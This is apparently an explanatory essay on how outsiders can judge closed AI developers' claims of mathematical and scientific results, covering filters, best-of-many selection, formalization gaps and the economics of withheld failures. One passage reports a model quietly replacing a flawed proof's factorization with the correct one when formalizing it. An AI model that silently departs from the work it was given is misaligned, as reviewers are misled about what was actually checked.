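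Outsiders who cannot check a result at all must rely on the base rate alone. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI said on 26 October that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense, which is part of another Millennium Prize problem. The company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until the committee reports or OpenAI releases the proof, outsiders can judge the claim only by how often OpenAI's announcements of this kind turn out to be correct.

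### The base rate among published outputs

Readers should judge a published result by the base rate among published outputs, which can be far from the success rate per attempt. In the earlier example of 2,000 attempts, a referee who receives one of the 250 finished proofs should start from the 80% accuracy of claims. The 10% success rate per attempt also counts runs that produced no finished proof.

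Most published outputs have also passed the developer's internal filter. Let s be the share of finished outputs that are correct before filtering, and suppose the filter passes a share a of the correct ones and a share b of the wrong ones. The base rate among published outputs is then

π = sa / (sa + (1 − s)b).

Suppose s is 1%. If the filter passes 95% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones, 16% of the published outputs are correct. If the filter is Lean, almost all of them are correct. A model with a very low hit rate can therefore have a more trustworthy list of publications than a much better model with a careless filter. A reader needs to know both the hidden hit rate and the hidden filter to calculate π.

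A reader can then add a check of their own. If it also passes 95% of correct results and 5% of wrong ones, and its mistakes are independent of the filter's, a result that passes has its odds of being correct multiplied by another 19, which raises the probability from 16% to 78%.

Developers also filter for importance, as OpenAI did in October, and this can favor wrong results. A flawed proof of a famous conjecture looks more significant than a sound proof of a minor lemma. If mistakes often make a result look stronger than it is, choosing the most impressive results will raise the share of wrong ones unless the developer checks them more carefully.

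### Checks with the same blind spot

The rise from 16% to 78% depends on the two checks making unrelated mistakes. Wrong results that got past the filter contain the errors that the filter tends to miss. A referee who tends to miss the same errors might pass 80% of these results. The odds then rise by a factor of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, and the 16% becomes 19%.

This is a practical problem when the same kind of model writes a proof, filters it and reviews it. *Decisions at the end of the world* (2026), a study from another field, used AI readers to audit tables of links between documents. After the researchers clarified a definition, the readers' agreement scored 0.952 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. But all the readers came from one model family, so the researchers took this as evidence that the audit was reproducible, not as independent evidence that it was accurate.

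One remedy is to use a different model for the review. *PaperFormalizer* (2026), a system that translates research papers into Lean, uses an OpenAI model to write the code and Anthropic's Claude Opus to plan the work and give the final review. If Claude is unavailable, the OpenAI model takes over its roles, and the system loses that protection. Models from different companies may still miss some of the same errors, since they are trained on much of the same mathematical writing.

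Searching through many outputs for one that passes a filter makes a published result even less reliable. Suppose a model can solve half of the problems it receives, with a 50% chance of success on each sample, and can't solve the rest. Every sample contains a finished proof, right or wrong. For each problem, the developer draws the same number of samples, applies a filter that passes 95% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones, and publishes one of the proofs that pass, if any do.

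| Samples per problem | Share of published proofs that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86% |
| 10 | 68% |
| 100 | 48% |

The model and the filter are the same in every row. When the model cannot solve a problem, a single wrong proof has a 5% chance of passing the filter, but the chance that at least one of 100 passes is over 99%. With 100 samples per problem, the developer therefore publishes a proof for nearly every problem, including the half that the model never solves. A reader who doesn't know how many samples the developer drew cannot tell which row applies.

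Approval by an independent referee with the same error rates as the filter would raise the 48% to 95%. Approval by a referee who passes 80% of the errors the filter missed would raise it only to 52%.

### A sound check of the wrong statement

Long searches do not make Lean's kernel less reliable, but a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem, and that person can make mistakes.

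Mistakes in formal statements are common even when specialists write them. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people wrote and reviewed formal versions of theorems from 50 papers in a leading journal. Repeated audits by two AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the 50, which the team corrected before release. In another 7 cases, the original paper had left out an assumption that the theorem needed. The same work reports 511 accepted fixes to FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, for statements that did not match their intended meaning. That is about one fix for every seven statements.

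The Annals audits also show that a second check can help a lot if it tends to miss different errors from the first. But AI audits make mistakes, and so do the people who grade them. *Fyan* (2026), a system for formalizing whole documents, includes an audit that compares formal statements with the original text part by part. On a standard test, the audit rejected 39 statements that were labeled faithful. After the labels were rechecked, only 10 of these rejections counted as false alarms.

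Searching for proofs also tends to pick out faulty formal statements because, as Adamczewski notes about *OEIS Open*, a conjecture is likely to be easier to resolve when its formal version contains a mistake. Suppose one formal statement in 100 is faulty and a model can settle half of the faulty ones. If it also settles 30% of the faithful statements, fewer than 2% of its accepted proofs will concern a faulty statement. If it settles only 3% of the faithful ones, about 14% will. A lower hit rate should therefore make a reader less sure that an accepted proof settles the original conjecture, even though the kernel has made no mistake. Faulty statements don't always turn up, however. Adamczewski reports that in an earlier project, someone reviewed all 44 conjectures that an AI system had resolved and found none. A reader can remove most of this doubt without knowing the hit rate by comparing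 the formal statement with the original.

A correct formal theorem also does not show that the written proof beside it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a school-level example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that used the wrong factorization, (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model used the right factorization instead, so Lean accepted the theorem even though the written proof was wrong.

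The same researchers compared OpenAI's September paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, with its Lean files. One lemma in the paper bounds a solution's derivatives using four additional derivatives of the input. The closest result in the Lean files needs five and reaches its bound through a different infinite series. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper's lemma is false, and Hansen told Hindustan Times that he thinks the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI said its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. A mathematician who only wants the main theorem can rely on Lean. The reliability of the model's unformalized proofs still matters to anyone who wants to reuse the stronger lemma, because they have to check the written argument.

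### A filter on 700 Erdős problems

Developers rarely publish enough about an internal filter for outsiders to see how well it works. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google DeepMind and its academic partners, is an exception. The team ran an agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems that Thomas Bloom's database of Erdős problems listed as open in December 2025. The agent's verifier, a language model component that judged proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, marked 212 answers as potentially correct.

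Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, then quickly cut the 212 answers to 27 candidates, at some risk of noisier judgments. Specialists examined those more carefully and consulted outside experts where it was unclear whether a solution was new. In the final count, 12 of the 212 answers were too ambiguous to grade.

| Stage | Number | Share of the 200 graded answers |
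|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | |
| Answers the verifier marked as potentially correct | 212 | |
| Answers that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 | 100% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Correct and addressing the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |
| Apparently new, in whole or in part | 5 | 2.5% |

The other 137 graded answers were fundamentally flawed. If the verifier rejected a wrong answer on each of the remaining 488 problems, it passed 137 of 625 wrong answers, or about 22%. If some of the rejected answers were correct, there were fewer wrong answers in total and the verifier passed a larger share of them. In both cases, it was much weaker than the 5% check in the worked example. Someone who received one of the 200 answers with no further information should have put the chance that it was a valid proof below one in three.

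The drop from 63 to 13 has a different cause. Fifty answers were valid proofs of something other than the problem Erdős meant, and many of these were trivial. Usually Aletheia had misread a technical term that the database defined elsewhere. In other cases the problem was misstated, sometimes by Erdős himself. For example, Aletheia found a correct and non-trivial solution to problem 75 as stated in the database. The database had copied the problem accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but outside experts said his wording was flawed. A proof checker would have accepted all 50 proofs if the formal statements had contained the same errors.

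Deciding whether a solution was new took the most work. Of the 13 meaningful answers, 5 pointed to solutions already in print and 3 rediscovered published solutions. Feng and colleagues had once counted nine apparently new solutions, but the number fell to five as they searched the literature and consulted more experts. They think it plausible that people had already found those five too but didn't consider them important enough to publish.

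Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI and formal mathematics, caution against treating 13 out of 700, or 1.9%, as the agent's proof-success rate on open problems. The 13 includes answers that only located an existing proof, and the 700 includes problems that were misstated or already solved. The study also does not show how many correct answers the verifier rejected. The 3% that Adamczewski and Bloom measured on their fixed list does not have these flaws.

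The percentages from the Gemini study describe one agent in December 2025 and should not be applied to OpenAI's later model. But the study gives readers of AI-generated proofs some idea of how much an internal filter can miss. Without the counts at each stage, an outsider would have seen only the 13 good answers and might have assumed the verifier was excellent.

### Errors in the October manuscripts

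OpenAI's October release gives less information about its filter, but errors were found quickly. The company withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts on 7 October, a day after publishing them, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A sign error invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on a construction from that manuscript. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists the changes as repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer hypotheses and dependencies, and one updated citation.

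The reports disagree about who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says outside experts did. In either case, the error got past whatever check OpenAI applied before publication.

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up about 2.4% of the release, but that is not an estimate of the error rate. Some revisions were minor, and the count excludes manuscripts with undiscovered errors. Few people can have read most of the manuscripts closely. Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he is concerned about the manuscripts that have no Lean proof and expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

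Infobae reported in late November that, according to OpenAI's repository, about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalization. If the formal statements are faithful, those results are almost certainly correct. That does not by itself justify the same trust in the other 58%, which have no formalization.

A list of finished formalizations doesn't support that inference, because it leaves out failed attempts. A false theorem cannot get a valid Lean proof, so the formalized group would contain no false theorems however many the unformalized group contained. The same selection effect makes a developer's published theorems look perfect. The inference would be reasonable if OpenAI had picked results at random, tried to formalize each one, and always succeeded. A hundred successes in a row on a random sample would make an error rate above 3% unlikely.

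The unformalized results probably have a higher error rate than the whole collection. Only correct results can be formalized, so every error remains in the unformalized group. If 5 of every 100 main results are wrong and 42 have Lean proofs, all 5 errors are among the other 58, an error rate of nearly 9%.

An unformalized result may still be sound. Lean's library covers only a small part of research mathematics, and some of the manuscripts run to nearly 200 pages, so many correct proofs would be slow to formalize. Coverage also seems to vary by field. According to Infobae, Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area, found seven relevant, and reported that only one had a formal verification. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined 38 families chosen because their problems are famous, and labelled half of them (19) as having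 a formalized main result. That is not far from the overall share, so there is little sign that OpenAI formalized mostly the famous results. However, Xie did not run the Lean files and assigned some labels after only a partial inspection.

Errors can also affect several manuscripts at once. The three withdrawn papers, for example, contain one independent error. Xie describes another family in which three papers share the same basic construction, so a defect in it could invalidate all three. Suppose that construction has a 10% chance of being wrong and the papers have no other weaknesses. Then there is a 90% chance that all three are right and a 10% chance that all three are wrong. If each paper instead had an independent 10% risk, those chances would be 73% and 0.1%.

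These connections can also work in a manuscript's favour, because a Lean proof of a shared lemma raises confidence in every paper that uses it, including papers with no formalization of their own. In one family on fluid flows, for example, Xie found Lean proofs for the lemmas but not for the main paper, so a reader can concentrate on the steps that remain unchecked. Such proofs are much more informative about an unformalized paper than the 42% is, because they check part of the paper's own argument.

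Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, was not surprised that an error had spread between manuscripts. He thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified results first. That would have separated the theorems readers can believe almost regardless of the model's hit rate from those for which the hit rate still matters.

### The best of many noisy measurements

In experimental science, a check usually produces a measurement rather than a yes-or-no answer, and selection can exaggerate a real effect as well as make a false one look real. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 compounds, none of which affects an enzyme, and a laboratory measures each once with normally distributed random error. Most readings will be close to zero, but the highest will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above zero.

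| Compounds measured | Average highest reading if none has any effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 standard deviations |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |

A single compound chosen in advance would reach 3.2 standard deviations by chance less than once in a thousand tries. A reader who sees the winner but doesn't know about the other 999 will therefore mistake ordinary luck for strong evidence.

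Real compounds differ in their effects, so the one with the highest reading usually has a better-than-average true effect as well as a favorable measurement error. Suppose the true effects follow a normal distribution around zero, with the same spread as the measurement error. The highest of 1,000 readings, which is the one published, is then about 4.6 standard deviations of measurement error above zero, and on average half of that is real. If the true effects have only half the spread of the measurement error, the highest reading is about 3.6 standard deviations above zero, and on average a fifth of that is real.

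The spread of true effects plays the same role here as the base rate in Bayes' rule. A reader who knows it, and knows how noisy the measurements are, can correct the winner's measured effect without knowing how many compounds the developer tested. Outsiders seldom know the spread, but they don't need it if the laboratory measures the winner again. The new random error is as likely to be negative as positive, so the second reading is right on average. In the example with equal spreads, it would average about 2.3. Repeating the same test does not remove a systematic error, such as one caused by the compound interfering with the measurement.

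### A laboratory hit rate from a closed model

Some developers of biological models do report how many designs failed. Chai Discovery did so for its antibody design model, Chai-2, in a 2025 technical report, *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate*. The model was closed to most scientists, since the company offered access to selected partners and did not release the weights. The company chose 52 target proteins that had no known antibody bound to them in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of protein structures, which made it harder for the model to succeed by copying a known answer. It tested at most 20 designs per target in a single round of laboratory work. About 16% of the designs bound to their target, and half of the targets had at least one design that bound.

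If each design had an independent 16% chance of success, testing 20 designs per target would have produced at least one hit on about 97% of targets. Only 50% of targets had one, so the targets must have differed greatly in difficulty. If the company tested about the same number of designs for each target, the success rate averaged around 32% on targets with at least one hit and was zero on the rest. A scientist with a new target therefore cannot assume that 20 designs will be enough.

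Outsiders can also use the failures to judge the assay. Suppose Chai tested 20 designs against each target and false hits occurred independently. An assay that passed 5% of non-binding designs would then have given at least one false hit on about 64% of targets, even if no design bound. Chai found no hits on half of its targets, which suggests a false-positive rate of at most about 3.4%. At that rate, Bayes' rule implies that roughly four in five of the reported hits were real. An outsider who saw only the successful designs could not have made this calculation.

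The 16% is still a rate for the designs that went to the laboratory. A design program can produce and discard candidates on a computer at very little cost, and a laboratory hit rate doesn't count them. Tested designs may be the right denominator for a drug company with the same software and selection procedure, since laboratory tests are the expensive part. But the 16% doesn't measure how often an unselected output of the model would bind, or how the model would perform on targets that its developer didn't choose.

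## What can be inferred from a developer's silence about failures

Chai Discovery reported how many of its antibody designs failed, but developers of closed models more often publish only their successes. Since around 1980, economists have studied the argument that silence about failures implies a poor hit rate, because a company with an impressive one would advertise it. Their studies are usually about salesmen and company managers. The argument is valid under certain assumptions, but several of them fail for closed models.

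### Why silence can mean the worst

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the argument with a box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague or say nothing, but may not lie. If the seller says there are at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty.

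The same reasoning applies to hit rates. Suppose a developer's hit rate per problem is 1%, 10%, 30% or 60%, and outsiders consider the four equally likely. The developer knows its rate, can prove it without effort or expense, and wants outsiders' estimate of it to be as high as possible.

| Rates that a silent developer might have | Outsiders' estimate after silence | Who would do better by disclosing |
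|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 30%, 60% | 25% | Developers at 30% and 60% |
| 1%, 10% | 5.5% | The developer at 10% |
| 1% | 1% | Nobody |

Outsiders who read nothing into silence assume that a silent developer has the average hit rate, 25%. Developers with rates of 30% and 60% would then disclose, so silence implies a rate of 1% or 10%. Once outsiders realise this, the 10% developer also gains by disclosing, and only the 1% developer has no reason to. Outsiders can reason this way before anyone has disclosed anything, and without past experience of the developer. Grossman was particularly interested in new products with a single seller, and a company with an unreleased model is in roughly that position.

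In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result for a salesman who has N pieces of data and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour, the salesman reveals everything relevant to the purchase because the buyer assumes that anything withheld is as bad as possible. Milgrom also showed that if the buyer has time for only k of the N pieces, the salesman shows the k best, and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the worst one shown.

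For OpenAI's October release, Milgrom's sceptical buyer would treat every unpublished answer as a failure, and so would take the worst-case bound of about 9% as an estimate of the hit rate. Outsiders should do the same only if OpenAI could easily have proved a higher rate and would have wanted to.

### Proving a success and proving a total

Grossman's seller can prove the number of apples by opening the box. A developer can prove its successes by publishing Lean certificates, but it has no equally simple way to prove how many attempts it made. Milgrom's result assumes that buyers can verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know." He suggested studying a salesman whose N nobody can verify, but did not do so.

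If readers don't know how many runs a developer made, a good developer cannot easily distinguish itself from a bad one. A developer whose model succeeded in 100 of 1,000 runs can drop 800 of the failures and report a 50% success rate. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) models a sender who can drop any observations and a reader who doesn't know how many there were. When readers cannot tell a real 50% success rate from an edited one, the better developer gains less by disclosing. This undermines the argument that silence means the worst, because that argument starts from the better developer's incentive to disclose.

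A known limit on the number of attempts would solve the problem. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender who runs one public experiment and can then run more in private. If readers know that the sender can run at most t extra experiments, the sender can run t uninformative ones and publish every outcome, which proves that nothing is hidden. A developer with enough computing power for exactly 1,000 runs could likewise publish all 1,000 results to show that it hid none, but only if outsiders knew the limit.

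Even a legal duty to report does not guarantee a full record. Dai and colleagues cite a study of 4,209 clinical trials that had to submit results to the US drug regulator in 2018 and 2019. Only 40.9% of them met the one-year deadline.

Grossman notes that sellers who cannot prove quality directly can instead offer a warranty. A lawyer who cannot demonstrate skill, for example, can charge $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss. A developer could similarly charge only for correct proofs. If each problem costs it $300 to attempt and it charges $1,000 for each one it solves, it loses money unless it solves at least 30% of the problems customers send. The offer would be evidence that it solves at least 30% of those problems, unless it was willing to lose money for the publicity.

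### Innocent reasons for silence

Outsiders may also not know whether the developer ever measured a hit rate. Measuring one requires a list of problems, a budget for each attempt and a judgment of every output. Researchers who try a new model on whatever interests them may keep no such records, and referees could take months to judge outputs that no proof checker can verify.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, explains why managers withhold news that would move their company's share price without changing its future earnings. If investors cannot tell a manager with bad news from one with no news, managers disclose good news and keep quiet about the rest. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a product test that is occasionally inconclusive. A seller who knows the product is poor says nothing, and buyers cannot rule out that the test was inconclusive.

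The effect can be large even when innocent silence is rare. Suppose the developer in the earlier example has some chance of being unable to disclose its hit rate, whatever that rate is, and otherwise discloses it whenever doing so would raise outsiders' estimate of it.

| Chance of an innocent reason | Rates at which developers choose silence | Outsiders' estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 1% |
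| 1% | 1% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 1% | 8.5% |
| 50% | 1% and 10% | 18.7% |
| 90% | 1% and 10% | 24.2% |

Among 1,000 such developers, 500 would be silent for innocent reasons, with an average rate of about 25%. Of the other 500, the 250 with rates of 1% or 10% would choose silence, and their average is 5.5%. The average over all 750 silent developers is therefore 18.7%. Innocent silence also helps developers with a 10% rate conceal it, though they would have disclosed it if outsiders had been more suspicious.

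A developer that fears a bad hit rate can avoid learning it by never counting, so outsiders should be less willing to accept ignorance as an excuse when counting would have taken only an afternoon. OpenAI had at least part of the denominator for its hit rate in October, since it gave a rough count of the problems it had posed.

A developer may later reveal that it knew its hit rate while it was silent. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, note that managers sometimes release information only after investors have learned bad news from another source, to show that the situation is better than feared. For example, if an independent test put a model's hit rate at 5% and the developer promptly published an older internal figure of 12%, outsiders would learn that the developer had chosen to withhold that figure.

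A developer that knows its hit rate can have good reasons to withhold information. The dangers and competition that lead developers to keep a model closed also apply to its failures. Even a failed virus design might help someone who could repair it, though supervised access might let outsiders count dangerous outputs without publishing them. Rivals could learn from a log of failures which prompts the developer used and which problems it considered promising. Economists call information proprietary if releasing it would reduce the firm's future earnings, and Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, considers firms that hold both proprietary and nonproprietary information.

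Safety and competition are much stronger reasons to withhold a model's outputs than to withhold their number. A statement that a model attempted 4,000 problems and solved 900 doesn't reveal how to make a virus, and it contains very little that a rival could copy. A developer that cites safety or competition for withholding its failed runs has therefore not explained why it withholds the count. But a high success rate at designing pathogens might itself encourage attackers, and a company worried about regulation might prefer not to advertise such a rate. That violates another of Grossman's assumptions, that the seller always wants to look as good as possible.

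Writing up failures also costs money, and even a modest expense can stop the reasoning early. Suppose the expense hurts a developer as much as a drop of five percentage points in outsiders' estimate of its hit rate. The developer with a 10% hit rate would gain only 4.5 points by distinguishing itself from the one with a 1% rate, so it stays silent, and outsiders should estimate 5.5% instead of 1%. Reporting a bare count costs much less than documenting thousands of failed proofs.

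OpenAI's silence in August about how many problems it had tried is some evidence against a very high success rate, because a company that had solved nearly all of them could easily have boasted about it. Such a rate was already unlikely because Noam Brown had admitted to failures. The silence is much weaker evidence for distinguishing a rate of 5% from one of 30%, since outsiders don't know how often a developer in OpenAI's position keeps such counts or how often it would publish a good one.

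### When readers expect hidden experiments

The models so far take the developer's information as given. But a developer also decides how many experiments to run, and it may run more when outsiders cannot see the number. Henry (2009), in *Disclosure of research results*, found that a biased researcher can be worse off when readers cannot see how much research was done. The researcher then does more research and, in equilibrium, discloses all of it.

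Suppose readers expect a developer to test its model on 100 problems, but it tests only 60, solves 30 and reports everything. Readers assume that it has hidden 40 failures, so they estimate a success rate of 30% instead of 50%. The developer can avoid this suspicion by testing the other 40 problems, even if it would have preferred to stop. Henry calls this the cost of proving one's honesty. The extra research can benefit society, so a law requiring disclosure can do harm by removing the need for it. However, Henry also identifies cases in which the researcher withholds evidence and such a law is more attractive.

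The mechanism works only if readers have a fairly accurate idea of how many experiments to expect. Outsiders did not have this for OpenAI's August release. When readers lack that knowledge, a developer gains little by completing the full programme of tests.

A large number of successes can also be persuasive. *Strategic private experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) models a person who gathers imperfect evidence one piece at a time and can hide whatever is unfavourable. In the model, this person can still convince a sceptical reader by presenting enough favourable pieces, provided each is precise enough. If the reader can take in only a limited number of pieces, persuasion fails when the person has too much at stake.

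How strongly a closed model's reported successes suggest that it is good depends on how much it would cost the developer to get them from a poor model. At $200 per attempt, a model that succeeds 90% of the time produces ten successes for about $2,200 on average, and a model that succeeds 1% of the time needs about $200,000. If the developer stands to gain only $50,000 from being believed, ten successes are decent evidence of the better model, because faking them would lose money. If it stands to gain $1 billion, even 372 successes are poor evidence, because the 1% model could produce them for about $7.4 million. To make faking unprofitable at that stake, the developer would have to show 50,000 successes, far more than people could read.

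Readers who expect selective disclosure may demand and receive better evidence. *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Loerke, 2017) models a sender who designs each experiment and can hide its outcome. When experiments are private rather than public, the sender persuades the reader less often and the reader receives higher-quality information.

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) gives an example of how much more reliable a test must be when the seller can hide failures. A product is equally likely to be of high or low quality, and a buyer adopts it only if at least 75% sure that the quality is high. The seller runs a test as many times as possible and shows the buyer one pass if there is any. High-quality products always pass. The buyer does not know how many tests the seller can run, only how likely each number is. The middle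 column gives the highest chance a low-quality product can have of passing a single test for a reported pass to still make the buyer 75% sure.

| Average number of tests | Chance that one test passes a low-quality product | Belief of a buyer who assumes there was only one test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 75% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 99.5% |

In every row, a low-quality product has a one-in-three chance of passing at least once, so a buyer who allows for the hidden tests should be 75% sure that the product is high-quality. The buyer can make a sound decision without knowing the actual number of tests, but needs to know roughly how many to expect. Suppose the buyer thinks the average is 10 when it is really 100, and the test passes 4.8% of low-quality products. A low-quality product then has an 83% chance of passing at least once. The buyer is 75% sure but should be only 55% sure,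 and adopts a product that a better-informed buyer would reject.

Arieli and Stewart conclude that, under fairly general conditions, a sender who can hide experiments does as well as one who has promised to publish everything. Dai and colleagues use a stricter definition of equilibrium and assume that everyone can see the first experiment. They show that the sender can then do worse if readers are uncertain enough about the number of further experiments and the public result leaves room for improvement. Suppose that a public test leaves readers 50% sure that a product is good, and that the seller can secretly run a decisive test and publish it only if it is favourable. A seller who publishes nothing more then looks suspicious, even if no second test took place. A developer that publishes only a middling benchmark score may face the same suspicion.

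### When a selected sample helps the reader

Selected evidence is sometimes more informative than a random sample of the same size. The University of Copenhagen's *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker* gives the example of an examiner who can ask random questions or let the candidate choose the best ones from a larger batch. The examiner learns more from a bad answer to a question the candidate chose from 100 than from a bad answer to a random question.

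Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, worked out when selection helps a decision maker. The answer depends on the reverse hazard rate, the probability density at a given value divided by the probability of a value no higher than that. If this rate is log-supermodular, which roughly means that a better underlying quality raises it proportionally more at high values than at low ones, the highest results from a larger sample always help more than the same number of random results. If the rate is log-submodular, the opposite condition, they always help less.

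Normally distributed measurement error satisfies the condition for selection to help. Suppose a laboratory measures the same compound several times and publishes only the highest reading. Each reading's error has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of ten readings is on average 1.54 too high, but its standard deviation is only 0.59. A reader who knows there were ten readings can subtract 1.54 and get a more accurate estimate than one random reading would give. With 100 readings, the correction is 2.5 and the standard deviation falls to 0.43.

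Errors with a long upper tail can have the opposite effect, because the highest reading tends to be the one with the largest error. For exponentially distributed errors, the standard deviation rises from 1 for a single reading to 1.24 for the highest of ten. Even a reader who correctly subtracts the average error would get a more accurate estimate from one random reading.

The best of many attempts can be more or less informative than one random attempt, depending on which success rates are plausible. Suppose outsiders want to know whether a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts or in 0.01%. A single random attempt will almost certainly fail in both cases, but the best of 100 will succeed 63% of the time if the rate is 1% and only 1% of the time if it is 0.01%. If the possible rates are instead 50% and 90%, the best of 100 is practically certain to succeed either way, so one random attempt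 is more informative.

These benefits all depend on readers knowing how much selection took place. In the example with normal errors, suppose the reader thinks the published figure is equally likely to be a single reading or the highest of 100. The right correction is then either zero or 2.5. If the reader subtracts the average of the two, the remaining error has a standard deviation of about 1.5, which is worse than for a single reading known to be random. For this reason, an earlier version of the paper by Di Tillio and colleagues treats uncertain and unanticipated selection separately. Outsiders are usually uncertain how much selection took place for a closed model, so they cannot count on the benefit.

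### Whether people discount for missing evidence

The theorem also assumes that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. Everyday markets cast some doubt on this. Most restaurants post their hygiene grades only when the law requires it, and universities often publicise only the rankings in which they do well. Costs or other innocent reasons might explain some of this, so economists have also run the disclosure game in the laboratory, where they can remove them.

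In one version of the experiment, a player sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and either shows it to a second player or says nothing. The second player then guesses the number and earns more for accuracy, while the first earns more when the guess is high. If both players reason as Grossman and Milgrom assume, only a player with a 1 has no reason to show it. In practice, players showed high numbers but often hid low ones, and second players who were shown nothing guessed too high on average.

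*What You See Is All There Is* (2020), by the economist Benjamin Enke, documents a more basic error called selection neglect. Participants had to estimate an average from a selected set of signals, and a substantial share of them averaged only the signals they could see. For example, if six numbers are 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and someone sees only those above 100, the visible average is 130, while the true average is 100. Further tests suggested that for many participants the missing signals did not even come to mind. A reader who judges a model by its published proofs without wondering about failed attempts makes the same mistake.

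*Persuasion Bias in Science* tested an earlier version of Di Tillio and colleagues' model with participants playing researchers, who could use private information to choose a favourable sample, and evaluators, who decided whether to approve. The researchers manipulated the samples much as the theory predicted and always benefited from being able to do so, but the evaluators' decisions differed significantly from the theory's predictions. Participants in laboratory games are not specialists judging work in their own field. Mathematicians such as Tao and Sutherland quickly noticed the missing information, but investors, journalists and customers also read these announcements.

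When some outsiders are less sceptical of silence, every developer has less incentive to disclose. In the example of four developers with hit rates of 1%, 10%, 30% and 60%, if half of the outsiders read nothing into silence, they estimate a silent developer's rate at the average of all four, about 25%. The other half correctly infer that a silent developer has a rate of 1% or 10%, and estimate 5.5%. The average estimate is then about 15%, so the developer with a 10% rate looks better by saying nothing. It would have published its rate if every outsider had been sceptical.

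## What a developer would have to disclose

Outsiders can infer little from a developer's silence, so they have to ask the developer for the missing facts. A single percentage would not be enough, because it would not show whether the problems were famous or easy, or whether the model was run once or a thousand times on each. Seven kinds of information would together let an outsider estimate all three hit rates.

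| What the developer discloses | What outsiders no longer have to guess |
|---|---|
| Every problem tried, and how the developer chose them | The number of problems, and the kind of problem the rate applies to |
| The number of attempts and the budget for each problem | Whether a solution took one run or a thousand |
| The stopping rule | Whether the developer gave up early or kept going until something worked |
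| Human help | How much of a success is due to the model |
| The internal filter and its error rates | How many wrong outputs it passed and how many correct ones it rejected |
| The outcome for every problem | Whether a problem missing from the publications is unsolved, or solved but withheld |
| A random sample of withheld outputs | What share of the withheld outputs is correct |

To calculate the success rate per problem, an outsider needs to know which problems the developer tried, which ones the model solved, and the budget. The success rate per attempt also requires the number of runs, including any the developer abandoned. The accuracy of claims requires the number of answers the model presented as correct, including those the filter later rejected.

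How the developer chose the problems matters as much as how many there were. Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 problems, gives the model a short trial run on each, and drops the 600 on which the model makes no progress. If the model then solves 100 of the remaining 400, the developer can report a 25% hit rate, although the model solved only 10% of the original list. The 10% rate is the better guide for a customer whose problems nobody has screened.

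A stopping rule is the developer's policy for when to stop attempting a problem. Suppose a model has a 50% chance per attempt of solving each of 50 easy problems and a 5% chance for each of 50 hard ones. A developer that attempts each problem once can expect 27 or 28 successes in 100 attempts. A developer that runs the model until it has solved every problem will need an average of about 2 attempts for each easy problem and 20 for each hard one. It will make about 1,100 attempts for 100 successes, a success rate of 9% per attempt, because most of the attempts go to the hard problems. An outsider who knew the totals but not the stopping rule might think the two developers had different models.

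People can help a model at several points. A mathematician might read a failed attempt and add a hint to the next prompt. If the model then succeeds, it has not done so alone. The prompt can also contain information about the answer. Huang's prompt, for example, included the fact that the theorem was true.

Filters reject some correct solutions and pass some incorrect ones. If a filter rejects 30% of correct solutions, a model that solves 100 of 1,000 problems gets credit for only 70. Even the developer may not know the filter's error rates, because measuring them requires grading some of the outputs it rejected as well as some that it passed.

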